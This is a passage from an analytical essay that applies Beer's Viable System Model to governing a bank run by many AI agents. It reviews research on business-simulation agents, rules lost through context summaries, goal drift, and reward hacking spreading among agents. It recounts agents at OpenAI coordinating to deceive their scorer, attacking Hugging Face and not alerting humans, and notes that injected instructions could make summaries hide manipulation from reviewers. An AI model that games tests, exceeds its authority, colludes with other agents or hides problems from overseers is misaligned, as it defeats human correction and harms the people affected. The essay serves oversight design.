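Many of these failures had causes other than a lack of foresight. In three cases from the vending simulation, the agent needed to check current conditions or remember earlier events. An agent running on Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse and none had sold for weeks. One running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan for a visit to a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the previous visit, and added four items. One running on GLM-5.3-Flash requested four deliveries that the warehouse could not supply, corrected itself, and made the same four requests five days later.

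The fixed-rule program set its stock targets from the previous 30 days of sales, allowed for delivery times, and did not predict how customers might change. It finished with about 211,000 yuan, while four of the five models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 and the fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 309,000. An agent could therefore do well in this simulation with disciplined stock control and almost no anticipation. Growth slowed between the early and late parts of 13 of the 15 runs, but Shi and colleagues point out that conditions had also changed, so the slowdown can't show whether the agents had failed to adapt.

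The bankruptcies in the online shops also had mixed causes. Money from sales reached the shops' wallets after nine days, and the agent then had to withdraw it to the bank account. Two agents running on GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived, which suggests that they failed to plan for the delay. But on 66 of the 177 days when a shop's bank account was overdrawn, its wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, and the agent only needed to withdraw it.

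Shipping, moving to the next day, withdrawing money and listing stock made up 71.8 per cent of all the agents' actions. Price changes made up 0.66 per cent, and half of the 18 models changed prices fewer than three times a year on average, although demand varied with the seasons and promotions. *MerchantBench* (2026), another shop simulation, calls this pattern "Control-Loop Narrowing". The agent's work shrinks to handling events from suppliers, and it rarely looks for new products or investigates why sales have fallen.

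Fan and colleagues don't think neglecting events explains why some models did badly, because models that joined more promotions ended up richer. But that result seems at least as consistent with neglect being the explanation.

The software company required more foresight because the market kept changing. The strongest models wrote programs that forecast cancellations and future cash under different scenarios. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy late in the run. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, became passive after building up a cash reserve, and lost all its customers partway through. Yet it is one of the three models whose best run ended with more than the starting $1 million. The score was cash in hand, so a company could score well even after losing all its customers.

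The finance simulation comes closest to testing foresight alone. An agent could ask for new funding, but the money took one to six months to arrive and investors were harder to persuade in bad times, so it had to raise cash before it needed any. In 84 per cent of Han and colleagues' runs, the company ran out of cash before the end. Even here, other errors could have contributed, because the agent could take only one action a month and updating the accounts counted as one. A model with 9 billion parameters did much better than one with 397 billion, so a larger model did not necessarily help.

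In all four simulations, a single agent ran the whole business. The results suggest that agents often fail to look ahead even when nobody else can do it for them, but they don't show whether a separate anticipation function would help. *MiniCorp* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it simulates a company of agents in different roles. The company was more willing to give up short-term profit to establish new products when its agents had explicit long-term guidance. The experiment covered ten business situations, with only two runs of each, over eight simulated weeks. It suggests that agents can act for the future when told to, but someone still has to work out what the guidance should be.

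### Missing, or cut off

In one of the two failures of anticipation that Beer describes, the function is missing altogether, and control and policy tend to merge. Policymakers have usually been promoted from control and feel uncomfortable without clear duties. When something goes wrong in daily operations, they get absorbed in the problem they understand and never return to policy. Beer compares such an organisation to a cat whose higher brain has been disconnected, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan. At the bank, executives would spend their days on the backlog, so the lack of anticipation would soon weaken policy as well.

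In the other failure, somebody does look ahead but has no working connection to control. According to a 1983 journal that Beer quotes, control then develops "narrow tunnel" syndrome, and anticipation is exposed to "flights of imagination". Each problem makes the other worse, because forecasters who never hear what operations can manage will propose impossible things, and managers who receive impossible proposals will stop reading them.

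This failure is harder to notice because the forecasts exist. An agent at the bank could write 50 excellent weekly reports on customers' assistants without the bank changing how it handles disputes. Sending the report to the right place isn't enough either. In *MiniCorp*, one agent saw that a product listing should be switched back on but lacked the authority to do it, so it wrote to the demand lead, an agent that had the authority. The demand lead was reading the same data, but its plan for the week had other priorities. The agents exchanged 15,970 messages in the experiment, but that count doesn't show how many changed a decision.

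### A design that control has to answer

To look ahead, the bank needs a list of subjects, each with an owner and a date for the next scan, whether agents or people do the work. It might check customers' assistants weekly and consumer law monthly. Before installing a new model, it needs to make a new estimate of potential. The list should also include permissions. If each permission has a written reason and an expiry date, the fee waivers from the payment failure will come up for review even if nobody remembers them.

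Each scan should end in forecasts that can turn out to be wrong, such as "there is a 70 per cent chance that assistants will file more than 900 disputes a day by 1 October". "Customers are increasingly using AI" is too vague for that. The bank can score the forecasts by their squared error, as in the experiment on forced agreement, with lower scores being better. If the event happens, the 70 per cent forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09, while a forecaster who expected little change and put the chance at 10 per cent scores 0.81.

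If control acts on a warning and prevents the trouble, the forecast will look wrong when it is scored. Forecasters should therefore predict things that the bank doesn't influence, such as the number of assistants in use, or state what will happen if the bank changes nothing. Long-term forecasts also take years to score, so the bank would need some shorter ones to find out whether its forecasters are any good.

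*Frontier Autolab* (2026) provides a model for the next steps. It simulates a company living through fifty years of technological change. In each era, three agents separately write memos on new technology, products and the market. Another agent criticises the memos, and a chief executive agent decides after seeing the memos and the criticism. A judge then compares the decision with what actually happened before the next era begins. The pattern is more useful than the results, because there were only four runs, they differed in how the agents were organised, and one model played every role in each run, including the judge. The model may also have known how history turned out, a problem the paper calls "temporal leakage".

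At the bank, control would have to answer every proposal within a set time, perhaps ten working days. It could accept the proposal, reject it with a reason, or set a condition, such as "start adding capacity if these disputes pass 600 a day". If anticipation still disagreed, or if control missed the deadline, the matter would go to policy. The bank would keep both the forecast and the answer on record so that it could later check whether control had been right to reject warnings.

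Requiring control to answer proposals only works if there are few enough for it to consider properly. Beer's second axiom of management holds that the variety of control equals the variety of anticipation. An agent could easily produce 200 proposals a week, and control would meet the deadline by rejecting them all with the same sentence. If control can examine five a week properly, anticipation has to choose the five that matter most.

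## What happens when no component keeps the purpose?

If control rejects a forecast and anticipation still disagrees, somebody has to decide between them, and in Beer's model policy (System 5) does this. The bank's agents can estimate the cost of handling more disputes from customers' AI assistants. But they can't calculate whether the bank should accept such disputes at all, or how much money it should give up to keep customers' trust, because those answers depend on what the bank is for.

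### Four questions for policy

Whoever holds policy at the bank has to answer four questions, and a written charter can record the answers:

- What is the organisation for? It settles customers' payment problems fairly and at a reasonable cost.
- Who belongs to it? The 1,000 case agents and their orchestrator belong. A customer's assistant does not, so it can make requests but can't give instructions.
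- What will it not do? It never closes an account without a person's approval.
- Who may change these answers? Only the bank's board may, by a recorded vote.

In *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies*, Pérez Ríos starts every diagnosis with such questions and thinks they are probably the hardest to answer. Beer found that even "What business are we in?" leads to an argument about who "we" are, because shareholders, employees and customers give different answers. He wrote that the biggest confusion of his professional life concerned the purpose of a health system.

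Policy also has to keep the organisation recognisable while everything else changes. Beer recalled an old philosophers' question about whether an apple is still the same apple after a large bite. Over three years, the bank may replace every model, agent and procedure, and staff will then need the charter to judge whether the new agents are still doing the job the bank gave the old ones.

### How policy sinks into control

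Beer's account of how policy collapses follows from his third axiom of management, which is that policy needs enough variety to deal with whatever control and anticipation leave unsettled.

Suppose anticipation forecasts that assistants will soon file half of all disputes, and control proposes keeping today's procedures. They can settle most of their disagreement themselves by comparing costs and dates. The few remaining questions, such as whether the bank should charge for disputes that software files, go to policy.

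Without anticipation, nobody challenges control's plans or brings questions about the future to the executives responsible for policy. The only problems that still reach those executives come from daily operations, which many of them used to manage, so they do control's work instead of setting policy, and the organisation can only react. They then have less time to ask what is changing outside, and less reason to appoint anyone who would. Clearing the day's backlog replaces the bank's purpose, even though nobody has decided to abandon it.

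This account comes from Beer's consulting experience rather than from measurements, and one step depends on human careers. An agent responsible for policy has no former job to return to, but it could still become absorbed in daily work if most of its messages are about that work. Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop, ruled on hundreds of individual requests for lenient treatment.

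### Undefined and conflicting purposes

Policy can also fail when the people responsible for it are paying attention. Pérez Ríos calls one such failure an ill-defined identity. If the bank's charter said only "serve customers well", one team could refund a customer who had been tricked into paying a criminal and another could refuse, and both would be following the charter. The agents would probably follow something more precise instead, such as the target for closing cases quickly.

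Pérez Ríos uses the term "institutional schizophrenia" for an organisation that has two or more conflicting ideas of what it is. Suppose the board decides to put fairness ahead of cost, but the shared records still contain an older instruction for agents to cut refunds by 10 per cent. Each agent may then serve whichever purpose it read about last.

Pérez Ríos also warns that the policies of different levels can be poorly connected. A team could hold firmly to a clear purpose of its own that does not serve the bank.

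### Losing a rule through handovers

An organisation can lose part of its purpose even if nobody disputes it. Suppose each agent at the bank writes notes for its successor, and the successor works from those notes alone. If every handover keeps the rule about closing accounts with probability p, independently of the others, the rule survives n handovers with probability

pⁿ

If a rule in the charter has a 0.99 probability of surviving each handover, it survives 100 handovers with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the charter has ten such rules, the chance that all ten survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

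Now suppose that after every tenth agent finishes, a program compares the notes with the charter and restores anything missing. A loss can then affect at most ten agents in a row. Over 100 handovers, on average about 5 per cent of agents would work without the rule, compared with 37 per cent without the check.

The program has to compare each agent's notes with the fixed charter, because comparing them with the previous agent's notes would miss a rule that both had lost. The checks also don't make losses rarer. The chance that the rule goes missing at least once in 100 handovers is still 63 per cent, and ten agents could close many accounts before the next check. For a rule that guards against serious or irreversible harm, it is safer to make the account software block the action until a person approves it.

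Real losses can be much greater than 1 per cent per handover. When a long task fills an agent's context, the program running the agent usually has it summarise its work, then deletes the rest, so the agent in effect hands over to itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in tasks that required agents to rebuild existing programs. The instructions included three rules against cheating: agents could not copy the existing program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original program.

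On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If every summary had lost a third of the remaining rules, almost none would have been left by the tenth. Much of the loss seems to occur in the first summary, and a rule included there seems to have a better chance of surviving later ones.

This was hard to detect from the agents' scores. For the two models with the largest contexts, summarising more often made no measurable difference to performance. Salle and colleagues explain that agents can recover the goal and their progress from files, but the rules existed only in the context. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about what to leave alone and how to work about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

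*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of losing the limits on a model's authority by keeping the task, the tools and the opportunity to misbehave the same. None of the five models exceeded its authority when it had its full context or when that context was shortened to a summary that included the limits. When the summary left them out, 87 per cent of runs ended in loss of control.

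### Rules that remain but lose their force

A rule can also stay in the notes but no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handover note mentions the approval but calls it a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

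In one test, Sun and colleagues replayed 64 handovers, nearly all of them damaged, through two setups. Agents chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. This fell to zero after the researchers restored four details: an explicit stop label, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. In a related test, adding the stop label alone prevented forbidden actions, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4 per cent. The bank's notes should therefore read "Stop: do not close this account until a person approves" rather than "approval outstanding".

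The researchers deliberately put the handovers through processes likely to weaken them, and set up the agents to treat the notes as authoritative. The results therefore show how much harm a bad note can do, but not how often agents write one. In a further test, the researchers told agents to check their authorisation, which cut forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent but did not repair the notes. An organisation could therefore behave well for some time while its records decayed, until an agent without that instruction read them.

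Handovers can add rules as well. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of agents' summaries contained permissions or requirements that the record contradicted. One summary turned a rejection into a requirement to get approval, though no such requirement existed. A program that checks notes against the charter should therefore look for invented rules too. Copying the charter word for word into every new agent's context would be simpler still, since no agent would have to summarise it.

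### Does the goal itself drift?

The handover experiments mostly concern limits on what an agent may do. Other researchers have tested whether agents keep pursuing the main goal.

The first dedicated study was *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). It put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails from the fund's stakeholders that pushed for the opposite goal without ordering them to change. The study measured drift as the fall in the share of available money that an agent invested in line with its goal. An agent that invested 80 per cent that way without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure had a drift of 0.2.

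All four models drifted. When the goal was stated plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling an agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. In another test, agents had to pursue the opposite goal for a time before returning to their own, and they drifted more the longer that phase lasted. Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction, in which an agent fails to sell investments that no longer fit its goal.

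*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. Each model then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several carried on in the wrong direction, and some identified the right goal but failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A bank that replaces its agents with better ones may therefore keep the old agents' drift if the new agents work from the same history.

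Menon and colleagues also tested redirection by changing the goal in the agent's main instructions after 15 rounds, without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that does not reason before answering consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. In a separate test with a planned change of goal, several models invested new money correctly but kept old holdings that they should have sold. If the bank's board put fairness ahead of cost, its agents might similarly treat new customers fairly but leave last month's unfair refusals in place, which is why a change of purpose needs a list of earlier decisions to reopen.

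Agents seem to have become much better at remembering the main goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, using about a thousand model calls each and summarising their contexts several times. They stayed on the goal 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Late in large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely, but nearly all of the agents' unplanned work still served the goal, and it often arose because the project had grown. When agents went wrong, they broke a rule about how to work rather than abandoning the game.

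These tests involve different tasks and models, but their results are consistent with what Salle and colleagues found. A current agent is more likely to forget its limits than its goal. This is dangerous because an agent that has forgotten its limits can still pursue its goal very effectively.

Repeating the goal does not prevent every kind of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between drift that occurs because the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts and drift that occurs when the goal is present but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to. At the bank, an agent might remember to compensate everyone affected by "the payment failure" but pay customers affected by a different one. The charter's general wording would not prevent this mistake, because the agent needs the date of the failure and a list of the affected accounts.

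### Rules that outlast their authors

An organisation that replaces its agents needs its rules to bind those that join later. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to do this in teams of eight programming agents. When a problem recurs, such as one agent changing shared code that another relies on, an agent can propose a rule. If the team adopts it, the software attaches the rule to a role, such as reviewer. Any agent that later fills that role has the same duty, and the software can block a change that lacks the required review.

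Du and colleagues ran ten software projects with three models and four arrangements, repeating each combination three times, for 360 runs in total. Teams that could make such rules met 19.8 per cent of their project's groups of requirements in full, compared with 14.1 per cent for otherwise identical teams that could not. The teams that could make rules also used about 70 per cent more tokens, the units of text that models process.

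A further test gave the rules to new agents working on a new product, without the old team's code or history.

| What the new agents inherited | Correct behaviour of the finished software |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same rules, also enforced by software | 41.2% |

Written rules helped agents who had never met whoever wrote them, and enforcing the rules helped further. But these were rules about how to do the work, and 87 per cent of those that lasted concerned reviewing and merging code, releasing software, or keeping evidence. The researchers set the purpose of every project, so the experiment doesn't show whether a purpose would last as these rules did.

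The method would also preserve a bad rule. At the bank, agents could reasonably adopt a rule about who checks a refund before payment. But a rule ending refunds over $500 would change what the bank does for its customers, so the charter should reserve that decision for people with authority over policy.

### When cheating becomes normal

Agents can also learn what an organisation accepts from what their colleagues get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty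 test pass, for example by having the program return the expected wrong answer.

The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
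| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. When the team record started empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

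Agents seem to have treated the label "accepted" as permission, but a teammate's cheat also showed them how to pass a test that no program could pass without cheating. That would explain why many agents copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

The habit carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Replacing agents may remove much of the habit, as long as the new ones don't see the old cheats.

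To test larger organisations, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

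Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked "accepted".

Behaviour also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the problems were in programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

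Every agent had the written rule in its instructions, so a rule lost in a handover can't explain these results. In Pérez Ríos's terms, the organisation had two conflicting ideas of its purpose, one in its instructions and the other in its acceptance test, and most agents followed the test. If the bank automatically accepts every case closed within an hour, fast closure may become its real purpose, even if its charter states a different one. The people responsible for policy therefore need to approve the acceptance tests as well as the charter. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

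### An organisation that nobody authorised

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI formed their own organisation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest independent account of how they organised is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

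OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent could not be solved that way. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

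About ten hours after the first message on the board, an agent called PHASEONE[big] arrived with the same task as the first agent and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes. PHASEONE[big] then acted as a manager, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

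Agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They named owners for pieces of work, announced a "HOLD" when others should wait, and allowed one another to veto a plan. They created mailboxes and, after some cases of mistaken identity, began signing messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived.

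Each agent had started with the aim of passing its own task, but together they adopted the broader aim of finding a general way to deceive the program that scored them. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, occasionally under pressure from agents assigned to recruit volunteers. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project and was mainly a search for information about the scoring. Much of the effort was based on the agents' belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

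Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Objections sometimes had an effect. For example, one agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during the main period joined the attack. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

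Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, and that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. They also think the impossible tasks contributed. They had only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. They warn that the model made mistakes in its reading and may have described the agents too charitably.

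They do not use Beer's model, so applying it to the incident is a separate interpretation. On that reading, the board had coordination in its holds and mailboxes, control in its assignments, and some audit, because agents tested one another's discoveries. It had a little anticipation, since agents tried to forecast when their machines would restart. It also had a purpose and a sense of who belonged, because agents wrote of "peers" and "the collective". The agents had built something close to a viable organisation, but it was not governable because it lacked a connection to OpenAI's policy, the fault that Pérez Ríos describes between levels of an organisation.

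A better charter might not have prevented this, because the agents knew their instructions already forbade the cheating. They also had no obvious way to raise an alarm, though it is unclear whether they would have used one. Wijk and colleagues found that agents who saw no way to report the problem did not look for one. OpenAI had planned for isolated agents, so it may not have made anyone responsible for watching them as a group. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it can't show whether anyone had that job.

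The board was also hard to get rid of. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and new agents created another within two days. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped running, including important coordinators of the attack. But the messages remained, and a later group of agents found them and began signing messages as earlier agents had.

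## How can a few people oversee thousands of agents?

The message board at OpenAI received 1,188 messages in its first three hours, or about one every nine seconds. A person assigned to watch it could hardly have read them all, let alone checked the work behind them. The bank has the same problem. Its 1,000 agents can settle 20,000 cases in an ordinary day, while a person who examines each case properly might get through 60.

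### The oversight inequality

Ashby's law also limits people who oversee agents. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta and colleagues write the condition as:

V(people) × G ≥ V(agents)

V(agents) is the variety of agent behaviour that needs regulating, and V(people) is the variety that the overseers can handle unaided. G is the gain from tools and procedures, such as automatic sorting, summaries, and rules that send only exceptions to a person. Telukunta and colleagues want the condition to hold at the busiest time, not just on average, and would block any deployment that fails it.

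Telukunta and colleagues accept that an organisation can only approximate V(agents) from telemetry, the automatic records of what agents do. The bank can count cases, kinds of action and minutes per review, but these are proxies. For example, 20,000 routine refunds may contain less variety than 300 complicated fraud cases. A filter that discarded cases at random would meet any workload target without improving oversight. A test based on workload can therefore show that the bank can't review cases as planned, but not that it reviews the right ones.

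Telukunta and colleagues also state the condition in bits:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, and H(O) is the variety of the overseers' responses. H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains for someone who knows those responses. This version can't serve as a test because, by information theory, it always holds, even for hopeless oversight. It is more useful when rearranged as H(A|O) ≥ H(A) − H(O). If the overseers have too few responses, the remaining uncertainty is at least H(A) − H(O), and the bank has to decide how much it can accept.

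### Five reviewers and 20,000 cases

Suppose the bank has five reviewers who each examine 60 cases a day, at about eight minutes a case. Together they can examine 300 of the 20,000 daily cases, so filters have to cut the load by a factor of about 67. Examining every case would take 334 reviewers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the cost of oversight can undermine the reason for using agents.

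Suppose also that one case in 1,000 is harmful and that the filter catches 90 per cent of these.

| | Cases a day | Harmful cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by agents | 20,000 | 20 |
| Sent to reviewers | 300 | 18 |
| Never seen by a reviewer | 19,700 | 2 |

Two missed cases a day add up to 730 a year. The filter is still very useful, because reviewers who picked 300 cases at random would find a harmful one only about every three days.

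Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 80 per cent of the harmful cases they receive, they miss another 3.6 a day, and the yearly total of missed cases rises from 730 to about 2,040. Each reviewer sees fewer than four harmful cases among the day's 60, which makes it easy to start checking less carefully.

Reid and colleagues describe how review deteriorates under such a load. Reviewers come to trust the agents' output and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests make approval a reflex, and in time the reviewers may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it. The bank could watch for warning signs, such as the median review time falling from eight minutes to one.

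The filter has to cut the load more on a busy day than on an average one. If a payment failure adds 6,000 cases, the filter has to cut the load by a factor of 87. If it flags a fifth of the extra cases as unusual, the reviewers receive 1,500 cases in one day, which is five days' work.

Growth has a similar effect. Telukunta and colleagues describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox", in which a company that automates the launch of new agents adds them faster than it can oversee them. If the bank doubled its agents to 2,000, it would have twice the cases but about four times the possible channels between agents. That is the worst case, since most agents never need to contact one another. Even without new agents, a model that let the bank settle 50,000 cases a day would require filters to cut the load by a factor of 167.

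### Small miss rates over a long horizon

Suppose one case in a million would be a disaster for the bank, such as an agent sending a stranger the records of every customer. If a fraction q of cases are disasters and the filter misses a fraction m of them, the chance that at least one gets past the filter in N cases is

1 − (1 − qm)ᴺ

The bank settles 7.3 million cases a year. If one case in a million involves a harmful action (q) and the filter misses 10 per cent of those actions (m), the chance that at least one gets through is about 52 per cent in the first year and 89 per cent over three years, even though the filter gets no worse. For this kind of harm, the bank should make the action impossible without a person's approval instead of relying on detection.

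The formula assumes that misses are independent, but a filter tends to miss the same kind of case. The 730 missed cases might all involve customers who describe their problems in an unusual way. If the shared records mark those cases as correctly settled, other agents may copy how they were handled.

Estimating how many harmful cases the filter misses is also hard, because only about one in 9,850 of the cases it passes is harmful. If the reviewers spent a tenth of their time on a random sample of passed cases, they would examine 30 a day and find a harmful one about every eleven months. Planting known faults gives a quicker estimate, but only for faults that staff have thought of.

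### What a reviewer needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives four conditions for useful review. The reviewer must have adequate evidence, enough time to examine it, the power to step in, and some way to change the result. A reviewer at the bank who sees only the agent's own account of a case lacks adequate evidence. One who sees the case after the money has gone can't change the result, even with the formal authority to do so.

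The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the decisions. One assumption it lists as flawed is that an automated system will hand over atypical cases to a person. The bank's filter depends on this assumption, but a case can be harmful without the software flagging it as unusual.

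The same publication cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the bank blamed its reviewers for 730 cases they never saw, it would have no reason to fix the filter.

Agents could do more of the reviewing, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. It also cites research finding that oversight is hardest to scale when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. An agent can write a plausible reason for refusing a refund in seconds, while a person might need half an hour to check it.

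### Reducing what reaches people

Limits and summaries both reduce the reviewers' load, but only limits change what agents do. If the account software won't let an agent close an account, nobody has to search the day's cases for wrongful closures. If reviewers get a summary of 200 closures instead, all 200 accounts stay closed, and the summary omits most of the detail.

For the remaining cases, Telukunta and colleagues recommend three tiers: software handles routine variation, AI agents investigate anomalies, and people decide the rest. Each case that reaches a person should include the agent's goal, how its behaviour differed from what was expected, the system's proposed remedy, and a link to the full record.

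That link matters because an agent usually writes the summary. Telukunta and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in a document can make an agent write a summary that conceals the manipulation from reviewers. A fraudster could put such instructions in a receipt uploaded to the bank. Reviewers should therefore open the original documents in a random sample of cases, even when the summary seems clear.

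When many cases have one cause, grouping them gives staff fewer items to review. In the hypothetical incident where agents lock accounts over a harmless login anomaly, staff receive thousands of separate tickets. If the software traced each lockout to the shared entry that prompted it, staff could instead receive a single item reading "one classification, 4,000 lockouts". This requires the shared store to record where each entry came from and who used it.

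### Extending what people can do

A reviewer can also settle many cases with one decision. Suppose agents have wrongly refused refunds to 400 customers who recently changed address. Five reviewers would need more than a day to correct these cases individually, but a standing rule could settle all of them and any similar cases that arrive later.

If each decision covers ten cases on average, 300 decisions cover 3,000 cases, and the filter only has to reduce the load by a factor of 6.7. G in the inequality is still about 67, but it is now the product of the filter's 6.7 and the ten cases per decision. A filter that removes fewer cases can let more doubtful ones through, so it should miss fewer harmful ones.

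The same method multiplies a reviewer's mistakes by ten. Before a standing rule takes effect, a second reviewer could test it on a few dozen old cases, including some where it shouldn't apply.

To reverse decisions in bulk, the bank needs to know which cases relied on the faulty procedure. Telukunta and colleagues suggest routing all actions through a gateway that can undo each one or offset it, for example by returning a fee. But *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. The bank can sometimes delay an action to give a reviewer time to cancel it. For instance, it could hold payments to new recipients for an hour.

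Pausing works better if each team has its own switch, so that stopping the agents that handle card disputes doesn't leave customers unable to report a lost card. Telukunta and colleagues recommend timed drills every quarter. They report from running agent platforms that override and rollback procedures stayed useful only when staff practised them, though they give no figures.

### Why one audit cannot regulate a continuous system

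Agents need human oversight while they work, because testing them beforehand and checking their finished output both miss errors. Some organisations rely on examining a system thoroughly before they approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such testing can't cover everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions and so can't list every sequence of actions in advance.

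*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Ashby's law. An audit happens once, while a group of agents keeps producing new behaviour, so an audit alone is the wrong kind of oversight. Janssen calls this an application of the law rather than a proof.

Suppose a new fault harms 20 customers a day and is equally likely to begin on any day of the year. With an annual audit, it would harm an average of 3,650 customers before the next audit, even if the auditor always found it. With a weekly audit, the average would be 70. A single audit can still have a lasting effect if it leads to a limit that software enforces every day, but the ongoing regulation then comes from the limit rather than the audit.

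Once overseers find a fault, they still have to correct it quickly. Janssen describes oversight as a loop of sensing, decision and intervention, which runs only as fast as its slowest part. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a result from communication theory. If corrections can't travel as fast as disturbances require, regulation fails however good the decisions are. If a new procedure takes two days to reach the bank's agents, they will settle another 40,000 cases under the old one.

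Janssen also asks what would prove that a person could have intervened. An ordinary log records that a payment went out at 14:03 and that the rules allowed it, but not whether anyone had the authority to stop it or how long they had to do so. The bank would need to record both for each important decision. Even this would not prove that oversight was good, since the record could be false or the reviewer incompetent. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings from such records, but has not yet reported results.

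Interviews suggest that some public bodies treat approval as the end of oversight. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal). Project teams contacted the units responsible for data protection or security when something specific happened, such as a new project or a new use of data, and governance generally stopped after approval.

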